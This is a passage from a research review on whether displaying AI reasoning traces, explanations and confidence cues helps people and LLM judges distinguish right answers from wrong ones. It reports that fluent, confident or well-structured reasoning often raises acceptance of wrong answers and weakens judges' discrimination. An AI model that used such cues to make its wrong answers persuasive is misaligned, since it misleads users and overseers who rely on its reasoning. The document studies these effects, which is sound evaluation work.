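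All three groups overestimated their scores. The raw-trace group did so the most, because it expected the same score as the other groups but did worse. The researchers also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question, to see whether they could tell which of their own answers were right. Confidence averaged only 6.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the answer-only group, 4.7 points higher with the raw trace and 6.2 with the summary. These gaps did not differ significantly, so seeing reasoning did not measurably improve people's sense of when they were wrong.

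Both kinds of reasoning also made the AI more enjoyable to use. People who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores more, whereas trust predicted little after controlling for enjoyment. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with the AI also tended to overestimate more. These are only correlations, and the one with self-monitoring was weak (about 0.18), but it gives no reason to think that people who consider themselves careful are less prone to overestimating.

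Participants' descriptions of what they did help explain the scores. About 35% of the raw-trace group said they mostly took the AI's answers, and another 31% used the trace as a guide through the problem. Only 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the trace. Another 10% found the trace too long or confusing, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down". In the summary group, fewer people mostly took the AI's answers (27.5%) and more compared them with their own (28.6%).

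The total scores can't show whether people accepted the AI's right answers more readily than its wrong ones. If a summary made people more willing to accept both, they would gain some points and lose others, and the average score might hardly change, as happened with summaries in the experiment. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of anyone's score came from their own reasoning.

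### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when a response contradicted itself. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and contradictions in a preregistered experiment with 308 people.

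Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Palod and colleagues produced their one-sided explanations in almost the same way.

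| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers were often the ones people already found plausible. It is therefore more useful to compare the rows with each other.

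An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. (With explanations, d′ rose from −0.33 to −0.17, and the standard error of the change was about 0.16.) People rated the explanations almost identically as justifications, at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With an explanation, 28% of participants wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right, compared with about two thirds or more without an explanation or sources.

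Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This increased d′ from −0.33 to 0.15, a change of about three standard errors and the clearest improvement in discrimination in any of the three experiments.

It is less clear how the sources had this effect, because people mostly didn't open them. Participants clicked on a link in only 26% of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. Even among those who clicked, almost two thirds gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and generally accurate.

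Kim and colleagues warn that fabricated or irrelevant links might do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported. Their participants did pay attention to whether an answer had links. Twenty-nine said they had gone against Theta's answer because it had none.

Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%, close to the rate with neither sources nor an explanation. People also clicked on sources slightly less often when they had an explanation, though the difference was marginally significant. Readers have less reason to open a link when an explanation already seems to settle the matter.

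Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers accidentally included facts that contradicted the answer. The wrong answer to the Brazil question was yes, but its explanation listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't.

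This is encouraging because it means at least some people read the explanation and used what it said. But about 70% still accepted an answer that the explanation disproved, and in the Brazil example, they only needed division to notice. The researchers also hadn't assigned the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in three questions whose wrong answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

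### Why the results differ

Across the experiments, reasoning and explanations changed how people felt more reliably than they improved people's judgment. No raw trace, summary or one-sided explanation clearly reduced belief in wrong answers. People were also poor judges of what had helped them. They rated a defense of a wrong answer as highly as a defense of a right one. The raw trace went with the largest gain in d′, but people were least likely to say it had shown them how the model worked.

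Differences in the kind of text probably explain some of the disagreement. When a developer asks a model to explain why an answer is correct, the model will usually argue for it, and a competent model can argue decently for a wrong answer, so the reader learns little from the existence of an argument. A raw trace is different because the model wrote it before settling on an answer. It may contain false starts, repeated attempts or late reversals, and if these are more common when the answer is wrong, a reader could use them to spot errors without understanding the mathematics. A summary would remove most of them. As this theory predicts, d′ was higher for the raw trace (0.57) than for the summary (0.39) or the one-sided explanation (0.44), but the differences are much too small to confirm the theory.

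The other likely cause is how much readers could have worked out on their own. Most of the participants judging exam problems were guessing when they saw only the answer, so they had almost no judgment of their own for the reasoning to replace. But people can do LSAT questions without special knowledge, and those who followed the AI's reasoning may have stopped using their own.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this directly in a preregistered experiment with 752 people, who played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw a candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have and which counted for more than either of the others. In each round they made their own decision before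 seeing the AI's recommendation, which came with no reasoning, one line of reasoning or three lines. The reasoning was a streamlined version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it was closer to a summary than to a raw trace.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
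| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people had no more information than the AI, seeing its reasoning made them agree with it slightly more, and their accuracy improved modestly because the AI was better at the task. When they had important information that the AI lacked, the same tendency to agree lowered their accuracy. They still used the extra information, but it helped them less.

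The losses were small, two or three percentage points, and the right decisions came from an artificial formula. Chen and colleagues note that real experts might be more confident in their own knowledge, or more impressed by reasoning full of their field's jargon. Still, the experiment shows how the same reasoning can help one reader and harm another. It also fits the exam study, where people who thought they knew the answer did best without any explanation.

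### Newer studies and contrary results

Two studies from 2026 suggest that displaying reasoning better changes how people feel about it, or how often they agree with the AI, without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided chains of thought into self-contained steps, with clickable links showing which steps depended on which. Eighty people judged an AI's solutions to four school-level word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. Those who saw the new format found it more useful and easier to use than those who saw a standard chain of thought. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for the standard format, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests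 may have cancelled out any benefit. Both groups saw reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether either format was better than showing the answer alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered study of AI advice that combines several kinds of data, tested richer interfaces rather than chains of thought. People followed the AI more often with the richer interfaces but were no better at telling correct advice from flawed advice. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases.

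*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar split in a small experiment with abstract visual puzzles. The 27 participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing explanations. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only when they saw the explanations. The paper reports a better outcome for model-written explanations on LSAT questions, although Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from summaries on the same kind of task.

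Other evidence favors showing the reasoning. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025), in *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, had 84 people analyze data with an AI assistant. Those who saw its chain of thought were better able to understand the data accurately, and the results suggest that this indirectly helped them do the task. Showing the reasoning may be particularly useful in data analysis, because a user who reads that the assistant filtered the wrong column can recognize the mistake without redoing the analysis.

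Lim and colleagues also found that plain step-by-step reasoning can help people find errors. When it contained a planted error, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% when the model had answered directly with little or no working. They also raised fewer false alarms (7.7% against 12.5%). The counts are small (95.5% is what 21 out of 22 would give), and direct answers have few steps to search for an error. The problems were short and fairly easy, so readers could check the reasoning. R1's traces on the exam problems were far longer, and most of those readers couldn't have solved the problems themselves.

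None of these studies repeats the comparison between a bare answer and a raw trace from the same model, with right and wrong answers counted separately. That comparison matters most for readers who can't check the answer themselves, and it wouldn't need a very large study. If the raw trace does raise d′ by about 0.4, a study with 75 people per group instead of 25 would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase, or somewhat less if each person's eight judgments tend to be similar.

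## What makes a chain of thought look trustworthy?

Readers who can't check an answer still have to decide how much to believe it. They can see how long the reasoning is, how confident it sounds, when it appears, how it is laid out and how easy it is to read. Researchers have tested all of these cues, though not always with chains of thought.

A cue is worth following only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, so the odds that any given answer is right are 3 to 2. The model adds "I am certain" to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The sentence is twice as common among right answers, so seeing it doubles the odds to 3 to 1, and the reader should raise her confidence from 60% to 75%. In general,

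odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

If the model adds the sentence to 80% of all its answers, right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 60%. Researchers usually create this situation deliberately by adding a cue whether or not the answer is right, so any rise in trust is unjustified. But their participants don't know this, and people who sound sure often do know more than people who hesitate, so responding to the cue may be a sensible habit that fails in this setting.

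### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, and trivia questions to GPT-4o-mini. They measured each model's confidence on the exam questions by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

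They then asked the model to explain the answer it had chosen. Participants read the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. These explanations came after the answer, so they weren't chains of thought. But people without specialist knowledge score close to chance on the exam questions, so the participants were in much the same position as someone reading a chain of thought they can't check.

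In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, 179 participants saw nine versions of the explanations, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the model had already chosen its answer and the extra words couldn't make it more likely to be right.

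A long raw trace may be a reason for doubt. If a model writes more on problems that are hard for it, readers who take length as a sign of thoroughness would trust the model most where it is most likely to fail.

Steyvers and colleagues describe the readers' difficulty as two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the paper's illustration, a model gives its wrong answer a probability of 46%, and a reader who sees only the explanation gives it 95%. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Steyvers describing a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

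Using responses from the second experiment, the researchers found that both gaps narrowed when the explanation was worded hesitantly where the model was unsure and confidently where it was sure. To see how one change can narrow both gaps, suppose a model answers 300 questions, 100 at each of three levels of confidence, and its confidence is accurate.

| Model's confidence | Answers that are right | Reader's confidence, default wording | Reader's confidence, matched wording |
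|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 of 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 80% | 85% |

With the default wording, the reader's confidence is off by 27 percentage points on average. It also never changes, so it can't help her pick out the wrong answers (an AUC of 0.5). With the matched wording, her confidence is off by 10 points on average, and the AUC rises to 0.78. That is also the model's own AUC, because the reader now ranks the answers in the same order as the model. She can't do better from the wording alone. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, matched wording will make her confident in it too.

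The size of the overestimate in the real experiments depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so they included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM2 on 50% and GPT-4o-mini on 63%. A participant who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time would have overestimated its accuracy here, but might have been about right on everyday questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, which comes from comparing longer and shorter explanations within the same experiment.

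### Stated certainty

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested expressed certainty separately from the rest of the text by adding one sentence to the end of the reasoning. In the study, 68 participants each asked a simulated chatbot six factual questions and received prepared answers with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was sound for three questions and contained a deliberate flaw for the other three. In each set of three, one piece of reasoning ended with a confident sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", one with a hesitant sentence and one with neither.

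| | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Answers accepted | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident sentence | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| No added sentence | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Hesitant sentence | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |

Changing the added sentence from hesitant to confident raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, while changing the reasoning from flawed to sound raised it by 8. The change in confidence also raised trust ratings more. The effects are too close in size to say which change matters more, but their closeness is striking because the added sentence gave no evidence about the question.

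The flaws weren't subtle, either. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and concluded that it is not on the West Coast.

That conclusion is correct, which changes what the 86% means. As in the shirt example, bad steps lead to the right answer. Many participants presumably knew where Miami is, and accepting the answer was right whatever they thought of the steps. If the other questions worked the same way, the experiment doesn't measure acceptance of wrong answers, and every rejection would have been a mistake, including the extra ones that followed a hesitant sentence. The result still shows that participants noticed flaws, because they trusted the flawed reasoning less and accepted its answers less often.

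Sun and colleagues report average trust ratings for each kind of sentence and each kind of reasoning, but not for the combinations. If the two effects add together, flawed reasoning with a confident sentence would be rated about 4.00, and sound reasoning with a hesitant sentence about 3.89. The added sentence would offset the planted flaw.

In their comments, many participants said they had checked the steps, and one said that a single faulty step was enough to make them distrust the answer. People may well have done this on some questions. But they accepted most of the answers that came with flawed steps, so either they missed many of the flaws or they believed the answers anyway. It is quite plausible that they believed the answers anyway when the question was easy.

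Sun and colleagues write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning would have. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant either saw reasoning or could reveal it with a button. The experiment can only compare flawed reasoning with sound reasoning.

Confident wording probably matters less to readers who already have an opinion about the conclusion. In Park and colleagues' moral-judgment experiment, which also varied the tone of the reasoning, trust closely followed agreement with the verdict.

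### Timing

The same experiment tested whether it matters when the reasoning appears. One group saw it immediately with the answer. A second group saw it after a short pause that increased with the length of the text, as if the chatbot were still working. A third group had to click a button to see it, much as ChatGPT users open a drop-down.

Average trust in the information was 3.92 for the immediate group, 3.91 for the delayed group and 4.03 for the button group, and no measure differed significantly between groups. Sun and colleagues suggest that users were less sensitive to how reasoning appeared than to how reliable it was.

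The experiment was much weaker at testing timing, though. Each participant rated all three kinds of sentence, which allowed comparisons within the same person, but saw only one kind of timing, and the timing groups had only 22 or 23 people each. Based on the published spread of ratings, the difference in trust between the immediate group and the button group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 in favor of immediate display to 0.5 in favor of the button. That range includes both zero and 0.39, the gap between a confident and a hesitant sentence, so timing may have no effect or one as large as that of stated certainty.

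The pauses were also brief and the questions simple. People who watch a reasoning model work for several minutes may draw different conclusions from the wait than people who wait a few seconds.

### Layout

Model developers have invented many ways to organize a chain of thought, mostly to get better answers. Lim and colleagues tested six of them on readers. In terms of the $80 shirt with 25% off and 10% tax, they work roughly like this:

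- **Direct answer.** The model gives $66 with little or no working.
- **Plain chain.** The model is told to think step by step, and works through the discount and the tax in order.
- **Self-consistency.** The model writes five chains. The reader sees one that reached the most common answer, with a score for how many agreed.
- **Plan-and-Solve.** The model first writes a plan (find the reduced price, then add tax to it) and then carries it out.
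- **Least-to-Most.** The model splits the problem into smaller questions, such as "What is the reduced price?", and answers each using the earlier answers.
- **Buffer of Thoughts.** The model retrieves a general template, such as price × (1 − discount) × (1 + tax), and fills in the numbers.

The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, each worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. They looked for errors in the reasoning for one problem, rated how much they would rely on the reasoning for another, and answered questions about the structure of the reasoning for the third.

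| Format | Preferred overall | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Reliance (1 to 5) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain chain | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Self-consistency | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
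| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain ones better. Plan-and-Solve was the favorite but produced two and a half times as many false alarms as the plain chain.

This contrast comes from a very small sample. Plan-and-Solve won the overall vote by 13 people to 11. Its false-alarm rate of 19.2% is consistent with 5 responses out of 26, and the plain chain's 7.7% with 2 out of 26, a difference of three responses. If readers were equally prone to false alarms with both formats, a gap at least this large would still appear about 40% of the time.

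The difference in finding errors is harder to explain by chance. The plain chain's 95.5% fits 21 out of 22 and Plan-and-Solve's 57.1% fits 12 out of 21, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But Lim and colleagues planted errors in these two formats for only six problems, and each error had to fit the text of its own format. If two or three of the Plan-and-Solve errors happened to be harder to see, that could explain most of the gap.

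Participants said they would rely on the plain chain most, and it was also the format in which they found errors most often and raised the fewest false alarms. Among the other formats, reliance did not match how well participants found errors. Plan-and-Solve and Buffer of Thoughts ranked second and third for reliance, but they were the two worst formats for finding errors, behind even the direct answer. Participants were much better at finding errors in Least-to-Most, though they said they would rely on it slightly less than on those two.

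Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the error-finding problems, so the chains that participants rated for reliance had all reached correct answers without a planted error. A high rating was reasonable for any of them, so none of this shows misplaced trust in a particular answer. The danger is that someone might rely as readily on a Plan-and-Solve chain that contains a mistake.

People's preferences among the formats also depended on the question. At the end, 16 of the 50 chose the plain chain as best for spotting errors, more than chose any other format, and the results support that choice. For locating errors, 13 chose Least-to-Most, which had come second. For confidence in a decision, 16 chose Plan-and-Solve, 15 chose Least-to-Most and only 4 chose the plain chain, even though the plain chain had the highest reliance ratings. People seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped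 them check, but to have felt most confident with formats that broke the work into visible parts.

A visible plan didn't make the important steps obvious, though it may suggest that someone has thought the problem through. Lim and colleagues asked readers which step led most directly to the answer and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.30 for the plain chain, 0.26 for Plan-and-Solve and 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts. Readers agreed least about Buffer of Thoughts, even though it was the format in which the most responses (64%) identified a change of approach.

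Each format also came from a different prompt, so the texts varied in length, wording and detail as well as in layout. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this. They also used only one model, GPT-5. A stricter test would reformat a single chain, adding headings or a plan without changing any of the steps.

### Fluency and the feeling of ease

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in "processing fluency", and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that a statement is true. PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* describes a related "fluency bias" toward information that is easy to read. People also often rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists this "truth effect" among the weaknesses that make people vulnerable to convincing text from language models.

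How easily a reader processes a chain of thought (processing fluency) can differ from how fluently it is written. A smoothly written proof is hard to follow for someone who doesn't know the notation, and a specialist may read a page of clumsy notes with ease. The fluent wrong chain about the shirt is easy for most people partly because it leaves out the step that would have caused trouble.

Research on chatbots suggests that eloquence can make up for mistakes. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The study tested conversations, so it can't show whether eloquence would have the same effect on someone reading a chain of thought.

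Users may have taken the mistakes into account even though they rated the two systems equally. The systems differed in both style and accuracy, and users who liked eloquence and cared nothing about accuracy would have rated the eloquent one higher. The equal ratings suggest that either the two differences cancelled out or neither had much influence. The first possibility resembles Sun and colleagues' result, in which one confident sentence had about as much effect as sound reasoning.

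A Penn State study also found that people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when it gave them misinformation (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The researchers' explanation is that conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and judgment. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, adds that a chatbot's reply seems tailored because it addresses the user's particular question. A chatty reply may therefore win trust because it seems more human or more personal, even if it is no easier to read. A chain of thought that reads like someone thinking aloud could win trust in the same way.

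The experiments on reasoning and explanations give processing fluency only mixed support:

- The plain chain was the easiest of Lim and colleagues' formats to understand and the one people were most willing to rely on, as the theory predicts. But the direct answer came second for ease and last for reliance, and Buffer of Thoughts was the hardest to understand but came third for reliance.
- Longer explanations take more effort to read, yet they raised confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Readers may have taken detail as a sign of knowledge. One of Sun and colleagues' participants said they trusted the reasoning when it was very detailed.
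- A sentence saying "I am confident in my reasoning" hardly affects how easily the rest reads, but it changed how many answers people accepted.
- Palod and colleagues' raw traces, with their doubts and detours, won about as many acceptances for right answers as the tidy one-sided explanations did.

Ease of reading is therefore probably one influence among several, and detail or stated certainty can outweigh it. None of these experiments varied ease of reading alone. A researcher could test it by rewriting the same chain in smoother or clumsier prose while keeping its length, claims and tone the same.

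### When a cue is a fair guide

Readers have good reason to treat a clear explanation as evidence of understanding, because it is hard for a person to fake without knowledge. A student who explains a proof clearly has usually understood it, and one who hasn't will often stumble or go vague at the difficult step. Clarity is weaker evidence when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can write equally smooth prose with or without that understanding. Vidotto attributes this to training that aims at plausible language instead of truth, and to later training that rewards helpful and persuasive responses.

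Some visible features still give evidence of whether the reasoning is sound, and the clearest is contradiction. The Miami reasoning puts the city in California and then on the Atlantic, and a reader needs little geography to see that both can't be right. Several of Sun and colleagues' participants said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer had made them wary. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but the final answer may still be right, and a chain without contradictions can still be wrong.

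The agreement score in Lim and colleagues' self-consistency format may be another useful cue. If a model solves a problem five times and gets the same answer each time, it is less likely to be guessing than if it gets three different answers, though it could still be making the same mistake every time. Nobody in the study chose self-consistency as their favorite format, and its reliance ratings were among the lowest. But the study could show little about how useful the score is, because it included only problems the model had answered correctly.

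Visible self-correction is harder to interpret. Some of Sun and colleagues' participants said it made the AI more trustworthy, and one valued the moments when the AI "corrects itself and corrects its answer". A correction can mean that the model has caught a real mistake, or that the problem is difficult for it, in which case other mistakes may have survived. Whether a correction should raise or lower a reader's trust depends on how often corrected chains end in right answers, which will vary with the model and the kind of problem.

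Clear writing also makes the steps easier to check, whether they are right or wrong. That may be why Lim and colleagues' participants did so well with the plain chain, since the problems were short enough for them to follow. Readers who can't check the steps get the same feeling of ease from clear writing, but they can't tell whether the reasoning is sound.

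## Are LLM judges persuaded by fluent reasoning too?

In most experiments, seeing a model's reasoning makes an LLM judge accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. A few stronger judges accept fewer answers when they see the reasoning. Neither change means the judge has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The same answer with and without its reasoning

Tu and colleagues tested this. DeepSeek-V3.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, answered 500 questions from each of several datasets. Natural Questions asks for single facts, HotpotQA requires combining facts, GSM8K covers school arithmetic and MATH500 covers competition mathematics. Ten judges then assessed the answers twice, first without the raw reasoning trace and then with it. The prompt told each judge to reply only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain"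 otherwise, which counted as a rejection.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, only 23.2% of which were right. The acceptance rates and d′ values are calculated from the published error rates, which are shares of all answers. Each cell gives the figure for the answer alone, then the figure for the answer with its reasoning.

| Judge | Pass rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
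|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% → 84.0% | 84% → 94% | 50% → 81% | 1.01 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% → 83.6% | 95% → 94% | 75% → 80% | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.8% → 93.2% | 90% → 97% | 77% → 92% | 0.53 → 0.40 |
| Llama3-70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GLM4-32B | 69.6% → 87.0% | 97% → 99% | 61% → 83% | 1.53 → 1.42 |
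| GLM4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

All seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Its reasoning put the song on the wrong album and identified the girl as a fan named Amanda Kessel. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues suggest that chains like this mislead weak judges because everything after the first mistake is consistent with it.

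The reasoning does not seem to have helped Qwen3-8B at all as a judge. In 34.0% of the 500 items, it rejected a wrong answer shown alone but accepted it when shown the reasoning. Only 3.6% of the items were right answers that it had first rejected, so at least nine in ten of its switches to acceptance were mistakes. If it had reversed its rejections at random, about the same share would have been mistakes, because 91% of the answers it had rejected were wrong.

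Qwen3-8B was judging reasoning it had written itself, which a model might find especially persuasive. To test this, the researchers also had models assess their own answers immediately after giving them. On a different set of Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its answers this way. As a separate judge, it passed 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it saw only the answers. The reasoning seems to have raised the pass rate whether or not the model knew it was judging its own work.

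### Did the stronger judges read better or just reject more?

Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and conclude that they can partly use reasoning as evidence. In the best example, seeing the reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0% and cut the number of wrong answers it accepted from 110 to 29.

But Claude also accepted only 65 of the 116 right answers, down from 105. It rejected 40 more right answers and 81 more wrong ones, which raised its overall score because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than three to one. Rejecting every answer unread would have scored 76.8%, better than Claude did without the reasoning. If half the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered Claude's score from 81% to 74%.

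Claude became much more cautious. Its d′ also fell from 1.88 to 1.59, so it was, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. d′ fell for all ten judges. The fall for any one judge could be chance, and the ten results aren't independent because every judge saw the same answers. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the reasoning improved any judge's discrimination. People in Palod and colleagues' experiment did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw raw traces, but they could barely do so from the answers alone.

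The other datasets show similar costs:

- **HotpotQA:** DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 38% of right answers without the reasoning and 68% with it. It also accepted fewer wrong answers, but its agreement with the truth fell slightly.
- **MATH500:** On a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o, which was nearly perfect without the reasoning, went from accepting 1 wrong answer to accepting 6.
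- **GSM8K:** Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. However, 94% of the answers were right, so the judge gained mainly by accepting nearly everything.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 34% of the right answers when it wasn't shown the reasoning and 30% when it was. It could certainly do the arithmetic, but the prompt gave it no room to work anything out and told it to say "certain" only if it was sure. This method probably led Claude to reject some answers because it hadn't checked them, not because it thought they were wrong.

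### When a stronger model wrote the reasoning

The strong judges were no longer cautious when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. Tu and colleagues tested only six of the ten judges on its answers, but all six, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, passed more answers with the reasoning than without it. On Natural Questions, where 46.4% of DeepSeek's answers were right, the reasoning raised Claude's pass rate from 48.8% to 69.8% and GPT-4o's from 52.8% to 91.6%.

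GPT-4o's results for all four answering models show how much the source of the reasoning matters:

| Model that wrote the answer and reasoning | Wrong answers GPT-4o accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers GPT-4o accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% | 87% |

This time the judges lowered their thresholds and also became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both were good at spotting DeepSeek's wrong answers before they read its reasoning, but with the reasoning, GPT-4o's d′ fell from 2.50 to 0.68 and Claude's from 2.59 to 0.42, drops far too large to be chance. Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers instead of 12%, and it also rejected more of the right ones.

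Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Other research supports part of this explanation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then check each other's solutions. When the solvers were stronger, the checkers caught a much smaller share of wrong solutions but accepted only a slightly larger share of right ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

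Stronger models avoid the obvious mistakes, so the ones they still make are presumably subtler, but that can't fully explain the jump between the last two rows of the table. When GPT-4o saw only the answers, DeepSeek's wrong ones were the easiest for it to reject. Something in the reasoning must have changed its verdicts, and nobody has yet analyzed DeepSeek's chains of thought to find out what.

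### Irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods

To separate fluency from truth, Tu and colleagues edited Qwen3-8B's reasoning without changing its answers. They used a different sample of Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of the answers were right, and six judges, not including Claude. The edits went in stages:

1. They inserted a short paragraph of true general knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The sentences were well written but had nothing to do with the question, so they broke the flow of the reasoning.
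2. They made one of the facts false by changing 365 days to 100.
3. They made more of the facts false, for instance by giving an adult skeleton 100 bones instead of 206.

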